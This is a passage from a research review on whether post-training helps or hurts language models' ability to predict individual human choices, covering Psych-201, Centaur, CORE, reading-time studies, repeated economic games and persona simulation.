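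*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports large gains from specialized training in simulating experiments. Its model, Chiron, was tested on 15 studies that were not in its training data. Chiron's normalized error on the distribution of answers was 0.0755, against 0.1248 to 0.1638 for leading general-purpose models. The paper also explains why too little variety in a model's answers distorts simulated experiments. Researchers often express an effect as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups, so if a model predicts the right difference but half the human spread, the effect looks twice as large as it is.

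Fine-tuning can make the spread of a model's predicted answers more realistic without making their distribution match the real one. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared predictions with real answers to 22 survey questions. Fine-tuning raised the average variance of the predicted answers from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the 0.10 for human answers. It also made the models better at ranking questions by how much people would disagree, but not by their average answer. For nearly every question, a statistical test still detected a difference between the predicted and real distributions, and the fine-tuned models passed this test on no more questions than the original model did.

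## Psych-201: predicting individual choices in psychology experiments

Psych-201 is a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. A model predicts what one participant will do next from everything that participant has seen and done so far, whereas SimBench scores predictions for whole groups. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used Psych-201 to compare base models with several kinds of post-trained model. The base model predicted better in almost every comparison. However, the average difference was small, and a model that many of the same researchers had trained on human choices predicted unfamiliar experiments better than usual.

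### Transcripts and scoring

Psych-201 contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of experiments. Researchers contributed the data after a public call on social media, and the organizers checked each submission for obvious errors. The tasks include lotteries, moral dilemmas, economic games, memory tests, judgments about words, and choices between slot machines. The collection is 3.5 times as large as its predecessor, Psych-101, and has more data on children and on people from different countries.

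Each entry is a transcript of one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, and every response. In the paper's example, the instructions are to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it does not. The participant pressed R for "descentmajor", "bunkpunk", "seaplane" and "westscheme", and E for "bloodshed". Only the answer for "seaplane" is wrong.

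A model reads the transcript and assigns a probability to each response before seeing it. The log loss covers only the responses, not the instructions or the words shown on the screen. The researchers sum the losses over the tokens in each response, then average over responses.

Suppose one model gives the correct key a probability of 90% for every word and another gives it 99%. Their losses are 0.11 and 0.01 on each of the four words the participant answered correctly, and 2.30 and 4.61 on "seaplane", which the participant got wrong. The average losses over the five words are 0.54 and 0.93, so the model that gives the correct keys a higher probability predicts this participant worse.

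### How large the effect is

The study covers three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. The post-trained versions had instruction tuning, reasoning training, or training to process images as well as text. For each experiment, Binz and colleagues compared the log losses of the two matched models using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. They then averaged d over experiments. A positive d means that post-training made the predictions worse.

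The last column below converts d into the chance that a randomly chosen loss from the post-trained model would be higher than one from the base model, assuming that both models' losses are normally distributed with the same spread. A chance of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison with base models | Average d | Chance of a higher loss |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.11 | 53% |
| Reasoning training | 0.14 | 54% |
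| Vision training | 0.07 | 52% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2 | 0.02 | 51% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 | 0.04 | 51% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3 | 0.13 | 54% |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen3.5 | 0.16 | 55% |

All of these effects are smaller than 0.2, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect. That convention suits comparisons between two groups of people, but here both models predict the same responses. Some participants are hard for any model to predict, which widens the spread and lowers d, even if the base model has a slight advantage on nearly every participant. The effect's consistency across models is therefore better evidence for it than its size.

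Small differences in log loss also add up over a session. If the log losses in an experiment had a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, a d of 0.11 would be a difference of 0.055 nats per response. The post-trained model would then give each choice about 5% less probability than the base model, and would give a participant's whole sequence of 100 choices a probability about 245 times lower. Someone who only wants the most likely answer to a single question would hardly notice the difference, but it could matter to someone who uses a model to simulate long sessions or decide between theories of behavior.

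The best model overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, with an average log loss of 1.557. This means it assigned a geometric mean probability of about 21% to participants' actual responses. The average combines choices between two keys with freely typed words, so it is a poor guide to how well the model predicts any one kind of task.

### Newer models and the domains with the largest losses

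The Qwen base models improved with each generation, but the gap between them and their instruction-tuned versions grew from 0.02 to 0.16. Binz and colleagues take this as a sign that developments in post-training are making models diverge more from human behavior. Reasoning training probably contributed, since the post-trained Qwen3 models had it and the earlier instruction-tuned models did not. The trend comes from only one company's models. A wider gap also does not by itself mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones, because the newer base models are better.

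Newer base models may also benefit from data leakage. The Psych-101 transcripts, which overlap with Psych-201, were public before the latest Qwen models appeared. If some of them entered the pretraining data, this could have widened the gap, as leakage could have with the conversation corpora.

The losses were largest in psycholinguistics and reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, the average d ranged from 0.06 in economic games to 0.12 in reasoning and 0.18 in psycholinguistics. The psycholinguistic tasks include judging whether words exist, rating the similarity of words, and writing down the first word that comes to mind. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on these tasks because they model human language, and that post-training moves them away from that. People often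 reason with rules of thumb that lead to predictable errors. A base model can learn these errors from text, and training on correct answers then removes them.

### Whether post-trained models are only overconfident

One explanation for all these results is that post-training makes a model more certain without changing which response it gives the highest probability. Binz and colleagues tested this on the experiments with a fixed set of options by counting how often participants chose the model's most probable option.

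Sharpening a distribution doesn't change which option is most likely, so accuracy stays the same, although log loss can rise a great deal. For example, the two imaginary models in the word task both predict four of the five responses correctly. Accuracy can fall only if a model ranks a different option first, such as by predicting that the participant will press R for "bloodshed".

The post-trained models were less accurate than their base models across all three families and all types of training, so overconfidence cannot be the only cause of their worse predictions. For the same reason, no temperature setting could fully close the gap, as Li and colleagues found for ordinary text.

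The test does not show how much of the extra log loss comes from overconfidence rather than from a changed ranking of the options. One could measure this by fitting a temperature to each post-trained model on some participants and recalculating its loss on others. Any remaining gap would come from the changed ranking or from tasks needing different temperatures.

It is also unclear what the post-trained models get wrong. A stronger tendency to predict correct answers would lower accuracy only where most people reliably make mistakes or follow a habit, for example when someone keeps returning to a slot machine that has stopped paying. Post-trained models may also make less use of a participant's earlier choices, which would lower their accuracy in any long session.

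### The prompt format

Binz and colleagues gave every model the same plain transcript, without the chat template that post-trained models normally receive. This removes one of the main doubts about Kang and colleagues' conversation study, where the two models in a pair had different prompts. Omitting the template did not put the post-trained models at a disadvantage. When the researchers repeated the test with each instruction-tuned model's default template, every family did consistently worse, and Qwen3 did worst. The reported gaps are therefore smaller than those a user would get by pasting transcripts into a chat model.

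The models had to predict each response immediately, so the reasoning models could not write out any reasoning first. The researchers also did not ask the post-trained models to state percentages, a method that made such models far more accurate on opinion polls and reversed the result in SimBench. The study therefore shows that post-training makes token probabilities worse at predicting individual choices. A post-trained model might still do better if it could reason and state a forecast for each trial, though this would take a separate long response for each of the hundreds of choices in a session.

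### Reading times

Psycholinguists have also compared the two kinds of model on a less direct measure, the time people take to read each word. People read unexpected words more slowly, so a model that predicts words as a reader does should assign low probabilities to the words that slow the reader down. The standard measure of unexpectedness is surprisal, the log loss on a single word, in bits.

Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, tested 26 models on two sets of English texts. For the Dundee corpus, researchers recorded readers' eye movements, and for the Natural Stories corpus, readers pressed a key to see each new word. Kuribayashi and colleagues first predicted each word's reading time from its length and frequency and from the length, frequency and surprisal of the two words before it. They then added the word's own surprisal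 and measured how much the prediction improved. The table gives this improvement, where higher is better, for five matched pairs and a very small base model.

| Model | Dundee, base | Dundee, post-trained | Natural Stories, base | Natural Stories, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10.33 | 8.97 | 6.41 | 7.07 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 9.44 | 9.13 | 5.44 | 5.93 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 8.21 | 8.67 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
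| Falcon 7B | 9.08 | 11.18 | 7.61 | 8.54 |
| Falcon 40B | 8.53 | 9.06 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| OPT 125M | 15.65 | | 15.54 | |

The paired results in this study are mixed, although Binz and colleagues cite it as evidence that base models predict reading times better than their instruction-tuned versions. The post-trained models did better in 15 of 30 comparisons. These include eight of the ten that used surprisal, but only seven of the 20 that used two kinds of entropy, which measure how uncertain a model is before it sees the word. Kuribayashi and colleagues report no consistent effect in either direction.

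Their stronger finding depends on the fact that the largest base models predict text best but reading times worst. OPT 125M predicted reading times better than every model in the table. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most models fit reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny part of what large models now receive. After that, their predictions move away from human readers' expectations. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) adjusted models to fit reading times, which made them worse at predicting the next word.

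Instruction tuning raised perplexity on both corpora in all five pairs. Judging by the trend among base models, this should have clearly improved the models' predictions of reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues fitted a line to the base models' results and compared each post-trained model with it. The post-trained models fell below the line in 32 of 34 settings, so they predicted reading times less well than expected of a base model with the same perplexity.

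Prompting the models to complete the sentence with simple grammar, or as a person would, helped only a little, and 448 of 468 combinations of prompt, model and measure still fell below the line. When asked to rank the words of a sentence by difficulty, the models gave rankings that had almost no correlation with reading times, compared with correlations of 0.16 to 0.32 for surprisal. For opinion polls, asking a post-trained model directly worked much better than reading its probabilities, but this advantage evidently does not extend to everything people do.

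*Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) also reports mixed results. Instruction tuning improved the match with brain recordings, but it left the fit to reading times unchanged or made it worse for half the models tested. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Gao and colleagues (2025) found no advantage for instruction-tuned models over base models of the same size, which casts doubt on the improvement for brain recordings.

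### Centaur

In 2025, Binz and others introduced Centaur, the specialized model in the SimBench comparison. They trained the base version of Llama-3.1-70B on Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They minimized the log loss on only the human responses in each transcript. Like Suh and colleagues in their survey training, they adjusted only a small set of added weights.

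Centaur's training is post-training by this report's definition, but it keeps the pretraining objective and changes only the data. The model learns to predict whatever participants do, including their mistakes.

Centaur predicted choices better on Psych-201 experiments outside its training data, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10). This gain is about two and a half times as large as the average loss from instruction tuning. It is unlikely to be zero, but its size is uncertain, since two standard errors either side of the average gives a range of roughly 0.08 to 0.48.

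*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur outside psychology, on nine earlier studies of how programmers understand code. The participants had predicted a program's output, looked for syntax errors, or rated how readable the code was. Centaur predicted their answers better than the base Llama model did, although nothing in Centaur's training resembled reading code.

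### Criticism of Centaur

Some researchers doubt that Centaur understands the experiments. People tend to repeat themselves, so a model can often predict the next choice from the earlier ones without using information about the task. According to Oh and Gobet, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur kept most of its accuracy when they reduced the prompt to the participant's choices, and Liu and Ding (2025) found that it lost little accuracy when they removed the instructions. Each study used only four experiments.

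Oh and Gobet repeated such tests on 27 experiments, with eight smaller models that they had trained in the same way as Centaur. They measured how much of the models' advantage over random guessing remained. If a task has k options, guessing has a log loss of ln k, and the share that remains is

R = (ln k − loss with the reduced prompt) / (ln k − loss with the full prompt).

R is 1 if the model loses nothing and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

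| Prompt | Average R |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1.00 |
| Without the instructions | 0.84 |
| With stimuli and feedback replaced by vague words | −0.12 |
| Only the participant's choices | −0.26 |

Removing the instructions had little effect, as Liu and Ding had found. But replacing details such as the number of points won with a phrase like "some points" removed the whole advantage, so the models must have been using what the participants saw. Lehmen and colleagues similarly found that Centaur relied less on earlier responses than its base model did and gained more from information about the task.

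A model with no useful information can score zero by giving every option the same probability, so a negative score means the model gave too much probability to options people did not choose. The reduced prompts look unlike anything in the training data, and part of the drop probably comes from this mismatch rather than from the missing information. Measuring how much the choices alone can predict would require training a model on transcripts that contain only choices.

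Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the earlier trials. The trained models' predictions hardly changed in an experiment where participants picked the odd one out of three objects and trial order didn't matter. The predictions did change in an experiment where each offer depended on the participant's last answer. A model that had learned the structure of the tasks would behave this way, though the test covers only one experiment of each kind.

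Another objection is that accurately predicting behavior does not explain it. Oh and Gobet accept this and propose using such models to estimate how predictable people are in a given task. If a psychological theory predicts choices much worse than the model does, the theory is missing a pattern in the data.

### Smaller models trained on human choices

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen base models, with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. Model size made little difference on new participants in the same experiments. Training lowered the log loss of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters from 0.731 to 0.528, and the version with 14 billion parameters was only 0.019 better. Centaur, with 70 billion, scored 0.524 when the researchers ran it themselves.

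Larger models again tended to predict better on 18 Psych-201 experiments that were not in the training data. The log losses of the eight main models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Only three of the fourteen trained models beat the Qwen3-14B base model, which scored 0.869 without training on human choices. All fourteen had beaten it on the familiar experiments. For a new kind of experiment, a larger base model without such training may therefore work better than a small specialized model.

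Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, went further and left out the language model. Their model, CORE, has 452,608 parameters and has never seen any text except transcripts of experiments. It converts the transcript into speech sounds and passes them through six layers, each with a memory that links what it reads to the context in which it appeared. At every step, a layer updates its memory H according to

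H_new = H_old · diag(α) + diag(β) · v · kᵀ.

The factors in α make old associations fade, and those in β set how strongly the layer stores new ones. The vector k represents the current context, and v is the difference between the input and what the memory predicted for that context. The layer therefore stores mainly information that the memory failed to predict, an idea from classic theories of learning. To predict a choice, the layer retrieves values stored in contexts similar to the current one.

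Binz and Schulz trained CORE on seven million button presses from 137 experiments. On 597,873 choices from new sessions of the same experiments, its average log loss was 0.44, compared with 0.65 for Centaur and 0.55 for an ordinary neural network designed like those in language models. CORE beat Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies, but the comparison is unequal because Centaur had trained on only some of these experiments and the researchers had rewritten all the transcripts in a new format. The ordinary network is a fairer comparison, although a small part of the difference arises because it read word pieces while CORE read speech sounds.

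The researchers also ran CORE through the experiments to check whether its choices showed the effects reported in the original studies. It reproduced 50 of 67 effects, including all 11 in exploration tasks but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgment. Binz and Schulz attribute the weaker results there to CORE's lack of knowledge about language and the world, which human participants already have. Pretraining on text supplies this knowledge, and Binz and colleagues also found the largest losses from post-training in psycholinguistics. The test did not include unfamiliar experiments, where CORE would probably need that knowledge most.

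### The effect of the training objective

Centaur and the smaller models show that further training does not necessarily make a base model worse at predicting people. Oh and Gobet used Hermes and Nemotron, two families of models post-trained for general use, as controls to check whether any additional training would produce the gain. They conclude that the gain comes from the data on human choices. The usual kinds of post-training harm predictions because their data and rewards favor good answers over common ones.

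Reinforcement learning can also help to predict people's choices if the reward is suitable. Oh and Gobet describe a study by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned Qwen model to predict the share of people who would choose each of two gambles. The model reasoned in writing before each prediction, and its reward was higher the closer the prediction came to the actual share. It learned to write reasoning that improved its predictions, so reasoning can help to predict people if the reward does not depend on the correct answer.

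This reward works because the researchers knew what share of people had chosen each gamble. If the target were one person's choice, coded 0 or 1, a reward based on absolute error would favor forecasts of 0% or 100%. Training on individual choices would therefore need a strictly proper score, as training event forecasters does.

Oh and Gobet report that training on human choices measurably weakened abilities far removed from the training data. A model trained to reproduce people's choices in the laboratory would need further training to be a good assistant, and that training could undo some of the gain in predicting choices.

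## Predicting choices in bargaining, persuasion and repeated games

Post-training did little harm to predictions in the economic games that Binz and colleagues included in Psych-201. Shapira and colleagues report a much more lopsided result for games played over many rounds, where each choice responds to the opponent's last move. They tested 120 matched pairs from 23 model families on 10,050 decisions by real players.

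The researchers explain this with the social-science distinction between normative accounts of how people should act and descriptive accounts of how they do act. They think post-training makes a model's predictions more normative. It should therefore improve predictions where people behave roughly as they should, and worsen them where people bluff, retaliate or hold grudges.

### One game in full

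Three of the four kinds of game come from an earlier project, *GLEE* (Shapira, Madmon and colleagues, 2024). In a bargaining game from *GLEE*, Alice and Bob have ten rounds to divide $1,000. Alice makes the offers in odd rounds and Bob in even rounds, and an offer can include a message. The game ends when a player accepts an offer. If nobody has accepted after ten rounds, both players get nothing. Each round of delay costs Bob 10% of the money's value but costs Alice nothing.

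Two perfectly rational players would reason backward from the end. In round ten, Bob can keep everything, because Alice gains nothing by refusing. In round nine, Alice must therefore give him $900, since $1,000 one round later is worth only that much to him. Carrying the argument back to round one gives Alice $410 and Bob $590. If the players don't know when the game will end, a result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein applies instead. Alice's share is

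(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A δ_B),

where δ_A and δ_B are the fractions of value that the money keeps for each player from one round to the next. Here δ_A is 1 and δ_B is 0.9, so Alice takes everything.

Two language models played the ten-round version. Alice offered Bob $100, Bob refused and proposed an even split, and Alice accepted. Neither calculation produces an even split, though many people would call it fair.

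The GLEE researchers recruited 3,405 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing site to collect human data. Each person played one role against Gemini-1.5-flash, and the researchers excluded players who failed an attention check. The sums at stake were mostly imaginary, and the instructions for a player dividing $10,000 listed the average bonus as 15 cents.

The other two GLEE games are persuasion and negotiation. In persuasion, a seller who knows whether a product is good sends the buyer a message, and the buyer decides whether to buy. This repeats for 20 rounds, so the seller can build or lose a reputation. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller take turns naming a price, and either can leave and trade with someone else for no gain.

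The fourth kind consists of two repeated matrix games, in which both players choose one of two options at the same time and a table gives the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if both defect than if both cooperate. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The 195 participants played ten rounds of each game against strategies derived from GPT-4.

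### From token probabilities to a score

For each decision, a model receives the rules, the player's role and everything that has happened so far. The prompt ends with a half-finished line that the model can complete with "accept" or "reject". Shapira and colleagues read the probabilities of these words and rescale them to sum to 1:

p_accept = p(accept) / [p(accept) + p(reject)].

If a model gives "accept" 36% and "reject" 54%, with 10% on other tokens, its predicted probability of acceptance is 0.36/0.90, or 40%. In persuasion the words are "yes" and "no", and in negotiation a third option is to leave, which the researchers count as a refusal.

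They then code each human decision as 1 or 0 and calculate the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the decisions. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation counts as the better predictor. The base model gets its input as plain text, while the post-trained model gets it in its chat template.

### Base models ahead in repeated play

With 120 pairs and four kinds of game, there are 480 possible comparisons. Two filters removed 245 of them. One is the 80% threshold for permitted answers described earlier, and the other removes a pair if both models have a correlation below 0.3. The table gives wins for base models, then wins for post-trained models.

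| Game | Human decisions | Wins with both filters | Wins without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 to 4 | 100 to 20 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 to 4 | 87 to 33 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 to 1 | 94 to 26 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 to 13 | 99 to 21 |
| All games | 10,050 | 213 to 22 | 380 to 100 |

Base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families, with scores ranging from 17–0 for Llama to 5–3 for SmolLM. Their lead grew with model size. In bargaining, their median lead in correlation was 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. SimBench showed the opposite trend, as post-training helped the larger models, but Hu and colleagues asked the post-trained models in that study for percentages.

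Because a win can be large or tiny, the table compares individual correlations for two of the repeated games and a set of one-time lottery choices, discussed below.

| Pair | Bargaining: base | Post-trained | Repeated matrix games: base | Post-trained | Lotteries: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | −0.03 | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
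| Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Yi-34B | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

In bargaining, post-training usually removed most of a model's ability to predict people's choices. In the matrix games the loss was often small, and the Qwen3-14B base model's advantage was only 0.01. Even the best base models predict only moderately well, since a correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in people's decisions.

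### Prompt format and wording

The base models' lead of 9.7 to 1, described in the first section, falls to 5.0 to 1 when both models receive plain text and to 5.3 to 1 when both receive the chat template. A post-trained model might also do badly because it answers as itself instead of predicting somebody else. But in bargaining and negotiation, telling the models to predict what a participant had decided did not help the post-trained models. Base models won 105 comparisons to 3 with that instruction, against 101 to 5 with the standard prompt. Telling the models to act selfishly (100 to 6), to value fairness (98 to 4) or to follow a gut feeling (102 to 4) also made little difference.

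These prompts change the instructions, but the answer still comes from a single token, so the results show only that rewording the request does not fix a post-trained model's token probabilities. As with Psych-201, it is still unknown how well such a model would do if it could reason first or state a percentage.

### Filters, win counts and correlation

The base models' lead of 9.7 to 1 depends partly on the filters. Without any filters, they still lead clearly, by 3.8 to 1. Removing pairs that rarely give a permitted answer is reasonable, because rescaling a tiny probability produces noise. With only that filter, the base models lead by 284 to 50, or 5.7 to 1.

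The correlation filter is harder to defend, because it selects pairs by the quantity the study measures. In persuasion, raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 removes 13 of the 17 post-trained wins but only three of the 35 base wins, which leaves the base models ahead 32 to 4. Shapira and colleagues say that the base models' lead is statistically significant for every choice of thresholds, but one looser setting in persuasion gives 39 to 28, with a p-value of 0.11.

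The overall p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, also overstates the evidence because it assumes the comparisons are independent. All the pairs predict the same decisions, some share a base model, and 97 of the 235 comparisons come from Qwen models. The agreement across 23 families is more convincing than the p-value.

Correlation measures whether a model gives higher probabilities to the decisions that people were more likely to make. Unlike log loss, it does not penalize probabilities for being too high, too low or too extreme overall. Suppose 70%, 60% and 30% of people choose the first gamble in three lotteries. One model predicts 99%, 99% and 1%, and another predicts 55%, 45% and 45%. The confident model has the higher correlation with the human shares (0.97 against 0.69) but a much worse log loss (1.54 against 0.68).

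Correlation penalizes overconfidence only slightly, so using it makes the base models' lead in repeated games more impressive and the post-trained models' wins elsewhere weaker evidence that they would assign better probabilities. The example also shows how the post-trained models could have these wins and still have worse log losses on Psych-201.

### One-shot games and lotteries

Shapira and colleagues expected post-training to help models predict simple decisions without any history, and tested this on two further datasets. The first has about 93,000 human decisions from 2,416 matrix games that people played only once. Post-trained models won in 57 pairs and base models in 14 (4.1 to 1). Post-trained models led in all 12 types of game, by between 2.1 to 1 and 6.9 to 1. The second dataset has 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 against an 80% chance of $7. Post-trained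 models won by 62 to 28 (2.2 to 1).

In both datasets, many people faced the same problem, so the models had to predict the share who chose each option. In the repeated games, almost every decision had its own history, and the models had to predict one person's choice. The two kinds of test therefore differ in what the models predict, as well as in whether there are past moves by an opponent.

To check whether post-trained models predict more normatively, the researchers compared the predictions for one-shot games with the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. Human choices correlated with the equilibrium at 0.62, compared with an average of 0.41 for post-trained models and 0.28 for base models. The post-trained model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs of base and post-trained models. This fits the idea that post-training moves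 predictions toward rational play, which in these games is close to what people do.

The choice of equilibrium limits the weight of this evidence. About a third of the games have several equilibria in which each player simply picks an option, but for these the researchers used the equilibrium in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. That equilibrium is an odd norm. In a Battle of the Sexes that pays 3 for a player's preferred match, 2 for the other match and 0 otherwise, each player would choose their own favorite 60% of the time. They would earn 1.2 each on average, less than the 2 or 3 each would earn if one agreed to follow the other's preference.

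The study's results for individual pairs also do not match its summary. For the one-shot games, every listed correlation between a model and human choices lies between −0.13 and 0.16, so the 0.3 filter should have removed every pair, but 71 remained. The listed values may come from a single ordering of the options, while the win counts average over both orderings. Until someone explains the mismatch, the one-shot result is less certain than it would seem from its ratio.

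The lottery result is sounder, but it varies by model family. In the listed correlations for the Qwen pairs that pass the filters, the base model scores higher 19 times and the post-trained model seven times, with three ties. Post-training helped most when the base model was poor at the task, as with Llama-3.1-8B. Where the base model already had a correlation above 0.7, post-training usually lowered it slightly. For these choices, post-training may mainly teach weak models to compare two gambles from a description, which stronger base models can already do.

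### The first round

In the first round of the repeated games, before any history had built up, post-trained models predicted choices better than base models, winning by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

In bargaining, only the first-round lead is statistically significant. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, post-trained models led 20 to 12 over the first three rounds, which is also not significant, and base models led 93 to 23 over the next four. All four results point the same way, so the lead probably does change with the history of play.

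However, the first round of a long game differs from a one-shot game. GLEE excludes games in which a person would play at most one round. A player who refuses the first offer in bargaining knows that a counteroffer is possible, and so is already planning for later rounds.

### Whether post-training makes predictions normative

Shapira and colleagues conclude that raters reward cooperative, fair and socially appropriate answers, and that training on their approval shifts a model's predictions toward such behavior. They link this shift to the formula for the optimum of reward training. The formula is also consistent with the gains in one-shot settings, because training can improve predictions if people's choices earn more reward than the base model's.

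"Normative" can mean either behavior that people approve of or behavior that is rational for a self-interested player. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, raters would probably approve of cooperating, while the equilibrium is to defect. In the bargaining example, a fair split gives Bob $500, while the rational one gives him $590 or nothing. The Nash comparison supports a shift toward rational play, but the explanation based on raters implies a shift toward approved play. One could test which shift occurs by checking whether post-trained models predict cooperation more or less often than people cooperate. Correlation cannot show this because it ignores the average level of the predictions.

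Post-training also strongly narrows a model's probabilities, but this reduced spread can explain at most part of the gap. Making a model's predictions more extreme without changing their order usually lowers their correlation with people's decisions only modestly, and is unlikely to reverse its sign. After post-training, the correlation in bargaining went from 0.35 to −0.36 for Llama-3-70B and from 0.32 to −0.31 for Mistral-Small-24B. These models gave higher chances of acceptance to offers that people tended to refuse. The ranking of the decisions therefore changed, as Binz and colleagues also found for choices in Psych-201.

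A more serious alternative explanation is that post-training made the models worse at using a game's history. The researchers argue that if post-training had simply destroyed knowledge, the post-trained models would do worse everywhere, and that their wins on one-shot games and lotteries rule this out. But those tasks have no history, so a model that had become worse only at using a long record of moves would produce the same pattern of wins and losses.

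The base models' lead is largest in bargaining and negotiation, where copying a player's earlier choices is less likely to explain it. Accepting an offer ends these games, so every earlier decision in the record is a refusal. Copying would make a model predict refusal more strongly in later rounds, but it could not help the model tell a good offer from a bad one. The base models must therefore be using something else, such as how an offer compares with earlier ones. Copying, which critics suspected Centaur of doing, could also explain the lead in persuasion and the matrix games, where the record contains a mixture of answers.

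A direct test would give both models the same decisions with the history removed, shuffled or replaced by a short summary. If post-training weakens the use of history, these changes should worsen the base model's predictions much more than the post-trained model's. If post-training makes predictions normative, the post-trained model should make errors mainly on decisions where players retaliate or refuse a profitable offer, however short the history. The researchers tried a prompt without the dialogue, but at most five pairs passed the filters, too few to compare.

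### People playing against language models

In all of these games, people played against language models or strategies derived from them. Shapira and colleagues point out that GLEE gave the opponent an ordinary name, and that players of the matrix games knew only that they might face a person or a machine. This makes it less likely that people changed their behavior because they knew they were facing a machine. But the opponent's moves still came from a machine, and in a repeated game those moves affect the player's later decisions.

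Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the other player cooperated in every later round. It did so only when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. In the Battle of the Sexes, it failed to take turns, which is how people commonly solve that game. If the strategies the 195 participants faced behave the same way, many of the game histories contain long stretches of punishment and failed coordination, which may be rarer between two people.

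GLEE also offers some evidence that people handle such an opponent differently than a post-trained model does. In its bargaining game, the correlation between Alice's first offer and her final payoff was 0.63 when a person played Bob and 0.18 when a language model did. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. A post-trained model that expects a player to judge each offer on its merits would miss this effect, though a model may not expect others to play the way it does. None of the four datasets contains games between two people, so it is unknown whether base models would keep their lead on them.

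## Simulating particular people and varied personas

Researchers who build simulated survey respondents or practice users want to choose whom a model imitates. They may need one retired nurse, or a thousand different people whose combined answers resemble those of a country's population. They usually use a persona prompt, which tells the model which person or group to answer as. The prompt's effect depends on how the model represents different speakers, and post-training changes those representations.

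### A mixture of possible authors

In the mixture view of Kang and colleagues, introduced in the first section, a base model averages over possible speakers z and gives each one a weight p(z | c) that depends on the conversation c. A persona prompt adds some text x to the context. By Bayes' rule, the weight of each speaker then becomes

p(z | c, x) ∝ p(z | c) · p(x | c, z),

so speakers who would plausibly have written x gain weight and the rest lose it. Suppose one in ten possible speakers is a nurse, and a nurse is four times as likely as anyone else to write each sentence of a life story. If the sentences count as independent evidence, one of them raises the nurse's weight from 10% to 31%, and three raise it to 88%.

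A short list of traits such as "I am a 62-year-old nurse" gives the speaker's age and job but leaves their temper, beliefs and way of talking open. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs from the same list may therefore produce people who contradict each other on everything else. They don't regard this as an error, because each run has drawn a different person who fits the list. An experimenter who wants to keep one of these people has to add the new details to the context before asking anything further.

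Kang and colleagues argue that post-training makes the speaker's personality independent of the context. If so, a persona prompt can change what the model talks about but not the speaker's personality.

### Evidence from model activations

*The Assistant Axis* supports part of this claim. Lu and colleagues had three post-trained models answer 240 questions as each of 275 characters, such as an editor or a ghost. They averaged the models' internal activations for each character and looked for the directions along which the characters differed most.

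The main direction was nearly the same in all three models, with fantastical characters at one end and consultants, reviewers and analysts at the other. The models' default assistant voice was near the second end, only 3% of the whole range from the edge. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 27% from either edge. The default voice is therefore extreme on the main direction among the characters a model can play, as one would expect if post-training had pushed the model toward a single speaker.

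But a post-trained model still contains the other characters. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to the assistant. In simulated conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, the activations drifted away from the assistant, while in coding and writing tasks they stayed near it. The model's position depended mostly on the latest user message.

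The models' tendency to keep the assistant persona was clearest in roles that resemble it. When asked to be a lawyer or a researcher, they typically accepted the role but still described themselves as AI. When the researchers shifted Qwen 3 32B's activations away from the assistant, the model, playing an economist, stopped naming Alibaba as its developer and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. A larger shift made the models' prose mystical or theatrical. The study shows that post-trained models can leave the assistant voice, but not that they then sound like a particular person, because it does not test whether these shifts improve predictions of real people.

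### Life stories

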